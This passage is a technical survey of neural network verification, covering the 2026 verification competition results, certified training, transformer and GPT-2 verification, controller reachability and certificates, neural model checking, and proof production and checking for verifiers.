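Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known techniques, such as bound propagation with adjustable slopes and integer programming, with a GPU-based branch and bound that its developers call "maybe new". It scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on a series of papers going back to 2018. The same team also entered nnenum, a verifier that Bak published in 2021, which came eleventh. The comparison is not quite fair to nnenum because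 it ran without a GPU and attempted only about half of the groups.

An agent working for experts can evidently reproduce and combine much of a field's published work in two months. It is unclear whether it could have done so for someone with less expertise. Bak has written verifiers for years and helps organise the competition, so he knew which techniques were worth asking for. Many of the query groups had been public since 2022, 2023 or 2024, and teams may tune their tools to each group, so Vibecheck might do worse on unfamiliar networks.

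The organisers found no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN. However, they penalise a false proof only when another tool produces a counterexample, so a clean record doesn't establish that the verifier is sound.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

An ordinary image classifier is often too hard to verify, or not robust. Certified training tries to fix both problems. For each training image, it uses interval propagation to compute an upper limit on the network's error over the image's whole neighbourhood. It then adjusts the weights to lower both that limit and the usual error, which makes the network easier to bound.

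Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained six classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet resembles CIFAR-10 but has 200 classes instead of 10. "Proved" is the share of images where the network's label is correct and the verifier proved robustness.

| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timeouts |
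|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and those alone took more than 800 hours. Because of the timeouts, the results don't show whether the normal network in the first row or the wide network in the second is more robust. The normal network is robust on 66.04% to 72.62% of the images and the wide network on 60.28% to 74.61%, depending on how many of the timed-out properties are true.

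The competition included 60 of these queries, 18 of which had timed out in Kaulen's runs. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

### What makes a query hard?

People often describe progress in verification by the number of parameters (weights and constants) in the largest network that a tool can handle. This is a poor measure of difficulty, as α,β-CROWN's results on some of the groups show:

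| Queries about | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
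| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network here, but none of the 68 true properties of the controller, the smallest. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the controller properties. The difference in PyRAT's results is probably due to the input regions. Some VGG-16 queries let only a single pixel vary, whereas each controller query covers a ring of states around the point where the drone should settle.

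Networks with few inputs are much easier to verify, because the verifier can split the input ranges instead of the units. The lattice networks, an artificial type with many zero weights, have two inputs. Three tools solved each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries within 116 seconds, and many queries took about two seconds. In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours for its 41 proofs of the first property alone.

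The number of unstable units matters even when the function stays exactly the same. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always active and outputs z, so the verifier never has to split on it. But two units can replace it:

```
z = max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z) + 2
```

Both new units are unstable, because z − 2 can be positive or negative. ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, makes test queries harder by turning stable units into unstable ones without changing what the network computes.

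The size of the input region matters too, as it did for Reluplex. In one group of queries, about networks that recognise objects in a room from a robot's camera images, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 robustness properties for networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. But these queries cover camera movements far smaller than the shaking of a real robot's camera, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

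How a network is trained can affect the difficulty of verification more than the size of the perturbation does. Verifiers had far fewer timeouts on Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks trained for perturbations of 8/255 than on those trained for 2/255. Training for the larger perturbation probably leaves fewer units unstable, but it also lowers accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

Parameter count does matter for memory. Standard implementations of bound propagation keep the network's weights and the coefficients of all the bounds on one GPU, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* identifies as a practical limit on verification. The paper's method splits the weights and coefficients across several GPUs, using techniques from the training of large models. Larger networks then fit in memory, but the number of cases stays the same.

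### Small transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size. In the attention step, each part of the input, such as a word or an image patch, collects information from the other parts. The network computes both the information and its weight from the input, then multiplies them. Linear bounds on such products are loose. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the best linear bounds on ab allow every value from −1 to 1 at a = b = 0, where the true product is 0. The triangle for a ReLU unit with the same input range is off by at most 0.5.

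Splitting is also less effective for products than for ReLU units, because a ReLU unit becomes exactly linear once the verifier fixes its phase, while a product stays nonlinear however finely the verifier divides the ranges of its factors.

The competition's two vision transformers have two and three layers, with three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) in each layer. They label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many parameters as either network. The property to prove is robustness, meaning that the label stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN's team, which proposed these queries, first removed most images for which an attack succeeded or simple bounds were enough to prove robustness. Of the remaining 200, α,β-CROWN proved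 123 within 100 seconds each and Vibecheck proved 111.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries. This is weak evidence of what ACT can prove, because almost none of these queries has a known counterexample that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers in other groups.

### Language models

The competition's text queries cover small classifiers, not language models. A model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into numbers, and a separate network with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters classifies them. One such network recognises when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. For each query, the verifier takes the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence, and tries to determine whether the small network classifies everything in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and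 662 counterexamples. Neither kind of result shows much about actual text, because a new rewording may land outside the box and a counterexample inside it need not correspond to any sentence.

Two papers apply verification to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. One of them, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), starts from findings about how the model processes one input and tries to prove that they hold for all nearby inputs. Nearby inputs differ in the numbers that represent the text inside the model, not in the text itself. On GPT-2, the paper certifies properties of the attention step in the first two layers. In the first layer, CROWN, the bound propagation method that α,β-CROWN extends, did worse than plain interval propagation, although it had done better on small models.

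*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies GPT-2 one block (one of its 12 layers) at a time. The input regions come from paraphrases, much like the boxes in the competition. The paper studies simpler networks that researchers use to interpret parts of the model. Verification gives an upper limit on a worst-case error, and the strongest attack found gives a lower limit. The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sentence and block.

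GPT-2 is about 1,600 times as large as the competition's vision transformers, but these proofs cover only narrow regions and parts of the model. Language models in everyday use have billions of parameters, and the largest have a trillion or more. NeuralSAT's developers have also begun work on ZonoGPT, which Ladner and colleagues cite as a step towards bounding the values inside large GPT models.

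Verifiers are much further from proving a guarantee for every text a user might type. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model and look at its outputs may have to try every one. A verifier that also reads the weights can check many texts at once, but it needs a compact description of those texts, such as a logical condition or a pattern they all follow.

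## How are networks verified inside programs and control loops?

Network verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers that runs once. A deployed network is code that rounds its results, and in a controller it runs repeatedly, with each output affecting the next input. Researchers have combined network verification with symbolic execution and model checking to cover these cases.

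### Following paths through a network

Each ReLU unit acts as an "if" statement, so even an ACAS Xu network has far too many paths for symbolic execution to follow them all. Two tools from 2018 therefore followed only a few paths and looked for faults instead of attempting proofs.

*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) translates a small digit classifier into a program. Its tool, DeepCheck, follows the path that one image takes through the program, treating one pixel p as a symbolic variable and keeping the other 783 fixed. Each condition on the path becomes an inequality, b + cp > 0 or b + cp ≤ 0, where b and c are constants. DeepCheck adds the requirement that the network output a different label and passes the query to Z3. On each of ten training images, it found at least one pixel that could change the label on its own. A picture of a 3 had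 exactly one such pixel, and changing it changed the label to 8.

The path also shows how strongly each pixel contributes to the winning label's score. DeepCheck needed at most 21 attempts per image when it tried the pixels in order of this contribution, and up to 516 when it scanned from the top left corner. Even if Z3 finds no solution for any pixel, the label may still change on another path.

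*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepConcolic, a tool that moves from path to path. One of its goals is neuron coverage, which requires every unit to be active in at least one test. To activate a unit, the tool picks a test in which the unit's input is close to positive. It flips that unit's phase, keeps the phases in all earlier layers and ignores the later layers. With these phases fixed, the problem is linear, so a linear programming solver can find the nearest input that produces them. On a digit classifier, DeepConcolic activated 97.6% of the units, and about 14% of its tests were adversarial examples. DeepXplore, an earlier tool that follows gradients, activated at most 82.7% but finished within seconds.

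High coverage proves little about a network's behaviour. Together, the inputs 0.5 and −0.5 activate both units of the absolute-value network, but neither shows that the outputs can add up to 1. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also calls the activation of individual units too shallow a description of what a network does.

Encodings of the whole network replaced path enumeration for proofs because one bound can rule out many paths. In the absolute-value network, a single bound from the triangle relaxation replaces three queries, one for each feasible path (x positive, x negative and x zero).

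### Software verifiers on network code

Rounding can break even simple properties. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases over the real numbers as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for an x that is 0.000003 larger.

Program verifiers such as CBMC model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, so they could in principle check the code that actually runs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such verifiers on 912 C programs, about half of them known to be safe and the rest known to be unsafe. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

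| Verifier (2024 version) | Correct | False alarms | Wrong proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC reported a fault in 426 of its 492 answers, so some of its correct answers may be luck. Of the tools that made no errors, ESBMC was the most successful. Manino and colleagues all help develop ESBMC, but they ran the unmodified competition version.

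The tools did best on small pieces of code. ESBMC solved 72 of 86 programs that contain a single layer with at most ten inputs, but none of the 331 programs built from VNN-COMP queries, whose networks have 64 to 512 units. CBMC solved 80 of the 331, and no other tool solved any. In another group, whose networks encode CNF formulas, ESBMC solved all 12 programs with five Boolean variables, four of the 12 with eight, and none of the larger ones. The next size has 13 variables, and a computer could try all 8,192 assignments to the original formula in well under a second. The verifier can't exploit that simplicity because the program encodes the formula in floating-point arithmetic.

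Many of the false alarms involved functions such as exp and tanh, whose code was missing from the test programs. When Manino and colleagues added the code from MUSL, a standard C library, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on these programs disappeared. ESBMC solved fewer programs with the extra code because it had more to analyse.

Newer versions of a verifier do not always solve more programs. ESBMC once gave 295 wrong answers on these programs because of a bug in its k-induction implementation, which its developers noticed only after *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first edition of the benchmark. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved only 114, with no errors. For now, engineers have to choose between tools that handle larger networks but ignore rounding and tools that model rounding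 but rarely handle more than a few layers.

### Unrolling a controller

A controller's output changes the situation it sees next. Suppose a vehicle is at position x on a line and should move close to 0. Its controller N uses the two units of the absolute-value network:

```
N(x) = (ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)) / 2
next position = x + N(x)
```

N(x) equals −x/2, so each step halves the distance to 0. The vehicle starts between −1 and 1, and it must never be 1.5 or more away from 0. Bounded model checking for two steps needs two copies of the network:

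```
−1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1
and x₁ = x₀ + N(x₀)
and x₂ = x₁ + N(x₁)
and (x₂ ≤ −1.5 or x₂ ≥ 1.5)
```

A formula for k steps contains k copies of the network, so a network with n ReLU units contributes kn units and up to 2^(kn) combinations of phases.

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) verify controllers trained by trial and error. The first version of their tool, whiRL, used bounded model checking, which could find faults but seldom prove their absence. Version 2.0 adds k-induction and sends its queries to Marabou.

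One case study is Aurora, a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its network has 30 inputs (three measurements for each of the last ten decisions) and a hidden layer of 48 ReLU units. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. Because the controller cannot determine how the internet will respond, the transition relation T allows a range of new measurements at each step. Nine of the ten sets of measurements carry over to the next step, so T requires consecutive inputs to overlap, which reduces the search.

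If network conditions remain excellent, Aurora should eventually raise its rate. The query looks for k states in a row, starting anywhere, in which it never does:

```
T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ)
and N(x₁) ≤ 0 and … and N(xₖ) ≤ 0
```

An unsatisfiable answer means that Aurora raises the rate at least once in every k steps, however long it runs. whiRL proved this with k = 2 in a few seconds. Proving the opposite property, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate when conditions remain poor, required k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours, although five copies of the network have only 240 ReLU units.

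A stricter property was false because Aurora sometimes lowers its rate immediately after a period of excellent conditions. whiRL then ran a binary search over the size of the drop and, within seconds, found a limit that the drop never exceeds.

*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) builds on this work with a tool that generates both kinds of query from a script describing the property. But many tasks take too many steps for such shallow unrolling. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), controllers steer one spacecraft to dock with another, and in simulations docking took at least 50 steps on average for every network tried.

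### Computing the reachable states

Reachability tools track a set that contains every state the system could be in. At each control step, they bound the network's output over this set, then use the equations of motion to compute the next set. If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

The computed sets can grow even when the real system settles down. For the vehicle, interval bounds give x between −1 and 1 and N(x) between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding these ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5 for the next position, which already includes bad states, while the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After a second step, the computed range is −2.25 to 2.25. The ranges grow because interval addition treats x and N(x) as independent, although N(x) is negative when x is positive. Practical tools therefore describe the output and the state as linear or polynomial expressions in the same variables,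 and often split the initial set into small boxes.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 problems. CROWN-Reach comes from the team behind α,β-CROWN. The table gives the time that three of the tools needed for a proof on some of the problems:

| System and period | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
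| Double pendulum, 1 s | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor holding its altitude, 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training, 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Same robot, robust training, 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft keeping to a speed limit, 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

The quadrotor's network runs 50 times in those five seconds, ten times as many runs as whiRL reached for Aurora. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 boxes for that proof. JuliaReach succeeded only with an initial range a hundred times narrower for each position and velocity. The robot's two controllers have the same architecture, so their times differ because of training. The robust version was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

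Another problem is a cart that balances a pole. Its network runs every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to account for 500 runs. CORA found a proof only after reducing each range of initial values to 40% of its width, and CROWN-Reach found none.

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot whether to climb or descend. The query includes how the aircraft moves after the advice. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of ten one-second steps. A pilot may respond to most advice with any of several accelerations, but the tools modeled only a pilot who always picks the middle one and a pilot who always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. With the middle choice, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for initial vertical speeds of −19.5 and −22.5 feet per second and found violations at −25.5 and −28.5. With the more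 dangerous choice, only −19.5 was safe. Neither case covers a pilot who switches between the two.

How a tool models the system can also reverse the verification result. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. It found that a pendulum controller misses its target, while the other three tools proved that it reaches the target.

No network in the competition has more than a thousand units. The problems were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones as they did then. Their proofs also cover only a limited period, so the quadrotor might still leave its altitude range after the first five seconds.

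### Certificates

A certificate can cover runs of any length without unrolling. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state. Suppose the vehicle's goal is to come within 0.1 of 0. Then V(x) = |x| is a certificate, because it meets three conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is greater than 1 in every bad state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most 1, the next step lowers V by at least 0.05.

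V starts at 1 or less and falls until the vehicle reaches the goal, so the vehicle cannot enter a bad state on the way. V is never negative, so it cannot fall by 0.05 forever, and the vehicle must reach the goal. V is both a barrier function, which separates the initial states from the bad ones, and a Lyapunov function, whose value keeps falling until the vehicle reaches the goal.

A solver checks each condition by looking for a state that violates it. The query for the third condition is:

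```
|x| ≤ 1
and |x| > 0.1
and x′ = x + N(x)
and |x′| > |x| − 0.05
```

Since x′ = x/2, the last line holds only if |x| is below 0.1, which contradicts the second line, so the query is unsatisfiable. It contains the controller once and the certificate twice. The three queries can be joined with "or" into one. If the goal were a thousand times narrower, proving by unrolling that the vehicle reaches it would take 14 copies of the controller. With the certificate, the solver would still check only one step, though the required drop would be smaller.

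The hard part is finding V. For a realistic controller, researchers train a second network on sampled states to serve as V. A verifier then searches for a state that violates a condition, and researchers add any such state to the training data.

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) applied all three approaches to spacecraft docking. K-induction, combined with a training method designed to ease verification, could prove that the spacecraft eventually docks. Neural certificates could prove both docking and safety, while reachability analysis produced no guarantee. Certificates cannot correct a bad controller, though. In simulations from *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, even small networks learned to dock fairly reliably, but large ones were still not reliably safe.

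### Neural model checking

A network can also serve as a proof about a system that contains no network. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Neural Model Checking* to prove liveness properties of chips.

One of their examples is a controller for a buffer that holds up to seven packets. It fills the buffer one packet at a time, empties it again and repeats. The property is that the buffer becomes full again and again. A violation would be a run in which, from some moment on, the buffer is never full. To rule this out, it is enough to find a function V that falls at every step while the buffer is not full and can never drop below some minimum. The network that Giacobbe and colleagues show has these values:

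| Packets in the buffer | V |
|---|---|
| filling, from 0 to 6 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| full, 7 | 1 |
| emptying, from 6 to 1 | 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 |

V is one more than the number of steps until the buffer is next full. It rises only in the step after the buffer is full, when the wait has already ended.

For more complicated properties, the method adds an automaton that monitors the chip and visits marked states infinitely often only if the property fails. In the combined system, V must never rise and must fall whenever the automaton leaves a marked state, which makes infinitely many visits to marked states impossible.

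The tool trains a network with hidden layers of eight and five units on random runs of the chip. It then converts the weights to integers and uses the SMT solver Bitwuzla to search for a single step that breaks the conditions. If Bitwuzla finds one, the tool adds it to the training data and starts again, which happened in only four tasks. The converted network is itself the certificate, so the solver checks its integer arithmetic exactly, leaving no gap between real numbers and code.

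Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 tasks, with a limit of five hours for each. It completed 180, compared with 156 for a leading commercial tool, 117 for nuXmv and 57 for ABC, another academic model checker. Training usually took less than five minutes, and the solver's check took longer than training on 97% of the tasks.

The tasks are scaled versions of only ten designs, many of them built around counters and similar arithmetic, which suits the neural method. On a serial transmitter that does no arithmetic on its large data register, the neural method took minutes, while the other three tools finished in under a second. On a video controller, training got stuck and the method solved none of the ten tasks, while the commercial tool solved them all. When training fails, the engineer also can't tell whether the property is false, because a network that breaks the conditions is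 a failed proof rather than a counterexample.

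## What makes an "unsatisfiable" answer trustworthy?

Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network or program on it, but an "unsatisfiable" answer gives the user nothing to run. The user has to trust the solver, and network verifiers can have more than 20,000 lines of code. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) cites several reports of verifiers that declared an unsafe network safe.

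The usual remedy is to have the solver write a proof, which a separate program then checks. The checker can be short because it doesn't have to search for anything. Bugs in the solver then do much less harm, because a correct checker rejects any "proof" of a false answer.

### Proofs from SAT solvers

The proof from a CDCL solver can be little more than the list of clauses it learned. Take the five clauses that served to explain clause learning, now with numbers:

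```
1  (not a or b)
2  (not a or c)
3  (not b or not c)
4  (a or e)
5  (a or not e)
```

The solver learned (not a) and then the empty clause. To check a learned clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false and runs unit propagation. For (not a), it assumes that a is true. Clause 1 then gives b, clause 2 gives c, and clause 3 fails, so (not a) follows from the formula. The empty clause has no literals, so propagation starts from (not a), which makes a false. Clause 4 then gives e, and clause 5 fails.

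DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology) is a standard format for such proofs. It also records which clauses the solver deleted, so the checker can drop them too. But the checker still has to find out for itself which clauses propagate, and this can take as long as the original solving. LRAT, a more detailed format, lists them in order:

```
6  (not a)         using 1, 2, 3
7  (empty clause)  using 6, 4, 5
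```

LRAT checkers only have to look up the listed clauses, so they are simple enough that researchers have proved some of them correct with theorem provers. This matters because a buggy checker might accept wrong answers.

Both formats also permit some clauses that don't follow from the formula. Suppose a preprocessor introduces a new variable g as a name for "p and q". The formula doesn't contain g, so it can't imply the clause (g or not p or not q). But if a solution violates this clause, switching g to true satisfies the clause and violates no others. In general, the checker accepts a new clause if it can show that making one particular literal true would turn any solution that violates the clause into one that satisfies it. Adding the clause then can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

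### Proofs from SMT solvers

An SMT proof also has to justify the clauses that come from the theory solver. For linear arithmetic, a Farkas certificate does this. In the first example of the lazy design, the theory solver found that x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ −1 conflict. Alethe, a proof format that several SMT tools share, records the resulting clause like this:

```
(step t1
  (cl (not (>= x 0.0)) (not (>= y 0.0)) (not (<= (+ x y) (- 1.0))))
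  :rule la_generic :args (1.0 1.0 1.0))
```

The last line names the rule and gives the three multipliers. The checker adds up the three conditions, gets 0 ≤ −1, and accepts the clause. The other steps in the file are mostly resolution. Each further theory needs its own rules. A solver that can't justify a step may mark it as a "hole", so the user can see exactly what remains unproven.

### Proofs about a network

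Isac and colleagues added proofs to Marabou in 2022. Each proof is a tree that follows the solver's case splits, with a Farkas certificate at every leaf. For property A of the absolute-value network, the query asks for an x between −1 and 1 with y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.1. Splitting on both units gives four leaves:

| First unit | Second unit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| active, y₁ = x | active, y₂ = −x | y₁ + y₂ = 0 |
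| active, y₁ = x | inactive, y₂ = 0 | y₁ + y₂ = x ≤ 1 |
| inactive, y₁ = 0 | active, y₂ = −x | y₁ + y₂ = −x ≤ 1 |
| inactive, y₁ = 0 | inactive, y₂ = 0 | y₁ + y₂ = 0 |

All four contradict the query. Here is the full certificate for the second leaf, in which every multiplier is 1:

```
y₁ = x           y₁ − x     =   0
y₂ = 0           y₂         =   0
x ≤ 1            x          ≤   1
y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.1    −y₁ − y₂   ≤  −1.1
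sum              0          ≤  −0.1
```

The checker confirms that each split is on a unit that exists in the network and covers both phases, then does the arithmetic at each leaf. The triangle relaxation proves A without any split, but a checker can accept that shorter proof only if its rules include the triangle's upper edge.

Property B, whose query requires both outputs to be at least 0.2, shows why such extra rules are useful. Marabou can refute this query without a split, because a positive output always equals the unit's input. No Farkas certificate can justify that step, since the linear conditions alone have a solution at x = 0, as the triangle relaxation showed. The proof therefore records the two new bounds as lemmas:

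```
lemma 1   y₁ ≥ 0.2, so  x ≥ 0.2
lemma 2   y₂ ≥ 0.2, so −x ≥ 0.2
leaf      adding the lemmas gives 0 ≥ 0.4
```

Each lemma includes the name of the rule it uses and a certificate for the bound it starts from. Isac and colleagues' checker supports five such rules. Another of them is that the output is 0 if the input's upper bound is 0 or less. Without lemmas, the proof of B would need two splits and three leaves. In a large network, avoiding a single split can eliminate a whole subtree.

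Marabou also tightens thousands of bounds using only linear equations, and storing a certificate for each would take too much memory. Instead, it keeps two sets of multipliers for each variable, one for the current upper bound and one for the current lower bound, and updates each set whenever its bound changes.

### What the proofs cost

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 unsatisfiable ACAS Xu queries. Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving. They had turned off the parts of Marabou that tightened bounds without producing proofs, so the slowdown relative to the full solver was probably larger.

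The checker rejected 77 of about 1.46 million leaves. Isac and colleagues passed these to the SMT solver cvc5, which showed that all 77 were unsatisfiable, each within 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were right, but rounding errors had probably made some of its certificates invalid. So an exact solver that fails on entire ACAS Xu queries can still settle individual leaves.

Memory turned out to be a bigger problem. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trace each certificate back to the lemmas it uses and delete the rest. In the proof of B, for instance, Marabou might also have recorded that y₁ ≤ 1, which the contradiction doesn't need. They then look for certificates whose sum is far below 0, since the proof may still work after the checker replaces a lemma's bound with the looser one from the query. That fails for B, because replacing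 x ≥ 0.2 with x ≥ −1 would remove the contradiction.

The table shows average results before and after both steps. Solving times include satisfiable queries.

| Queries about | Leaves and lemmas | Checking | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 8 s | 266 → 295 s |
| Control systems | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 → 3 s | 87 → 93 s |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | 1,278 → 1,583 s |
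| Text classifiers | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 14.9 s |

With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original version proved 82 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on 57. By itself, deleting unused lemmas raised the number of proofs to 107, and no query ran out of memory.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes proving the property for a smaller network instead. The tool merges units with similar bounds and replaces their effect with an interval. A second proof shows that the smaller network allows every output of the original. In the absolute-value network, for example, we could replace the second unit with the interval from 0 to 1. The sum of the outputs would then be at most 2. This bound proves that the sum stays below 2.5 but is too loose to prove property A, so the tool would have to restore the unit.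 Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and give no measurements.

### Checking the checker

Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and could contain errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents a new checker that uses exact arithmetic and is written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The paper proves that whenever the checker accepts a proof tree, the query has no solution. This requires only the easy half of Farkas' lemma (a valid certificate rules out a solution) and a proof that every split covers all cases.

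The verified checker accepted all 456 proofs in the test, which came from networks with 137 and 32 ReLU units. It took about 25 seconds per proof, while Marabou took about 5.5 seconds to solve a query and Marabou's own checker took at most 0.03 seconds on average. The verified checker doesn't support bound lemmas, so Marabou had to work without them. The checker could check the proof of B with three leaves, but not the shorter one with two lemmas.

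Picid uses the Alethe format. It translates the LRAT steps of its SAT solver and Marabou's certificates into one file, which existing SMT proof checkers can read. Isac and colleagues used Carcara, a checker that calculates exactly but that nobody has formally verified. These are their results for Picid on one processor core, with average times for queries that all the tested versions solved:

| Queries about | Solving | Checking | Accepted | With holes | Rejected |
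|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 256 s | 173 s | 97 | 1 | 0 |
| Control systems | 90 s | 80 s | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Text classifiers | 19 s | 50 s | 203 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | 58 s | 9 s | 204 | 0 | 0 |

For one query about a control system, Picid answered "unsatisfiable" although Marabou had found a counterexample. Picid's only warning of the error was in its proof, which had holes marking the parts of the search where the error could lie.

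NeuralSAT can also produce proofs, but they contain less detail. According to Picid's developers, NeuralSAT's checker has to call an integer programming solver repeatedly to fill in the missing steps. They expect NeuralSAT to be faster because it leaves these steps out, but technical problems kept them from testing this. However, users must also trust the integer programming solver.

### Bugs in the verifier

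The 2026 competition showed how often verifiers go wrong. Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results together with counterexamples that were missing or invalid:

| Tool | Incorrect, or no valid counterexample | Accepted "unsatisfiable" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 |
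| CORA | 1 | 878 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 |

Some entries in the second column are not false proofs. Agate's developer blames many of its errors on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

SobolBox's low error count is more worrying. The tool estimates a network's range of outputs from samples, and answers "unsatisfiable" if this range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, because a violation can lie between the samples. The competition accepted 204 of them, and the organisers counted only two errors. They would have missed any other wrong answers for which no other tool found a counterexample.

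SoundnessBench, a set of 60 queries from α,β-CROWN's team, addresses this problem. In some of the queries, the team planted counterexamples designed to be hard for standard attacks to find. If a verifier answers "unsatisfiable" on one of these, the answer is wrong, even if no tool in the competition finds the counterexample. Another group of 100 queries encodes random 3-SAT formulas with known answers. The organisers plan to explore using known answers for scoring. These tests can expose bugs but can't show that a verifier has none.

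A checked proof shows that an "unsatisfiable" answer is right for that particular query, provided the checker is correct. The organisers eventually want to require such proofs, but so far only a handful of verifiers can produce them.

### Rounding

Rounding can mislead both the verifier and the deployed network. Suppose a network computes

```
output = max(0, x + 2⁵⁴) − 2⁵⁴
```

for x between 0.5 and 1. Over the real numbers, the output equals x. Double-precision numbers near 2⁵⁴ are at least 2 apart, and those just above it are 4 apart, so adding x changes nothing and the computed output is 0.

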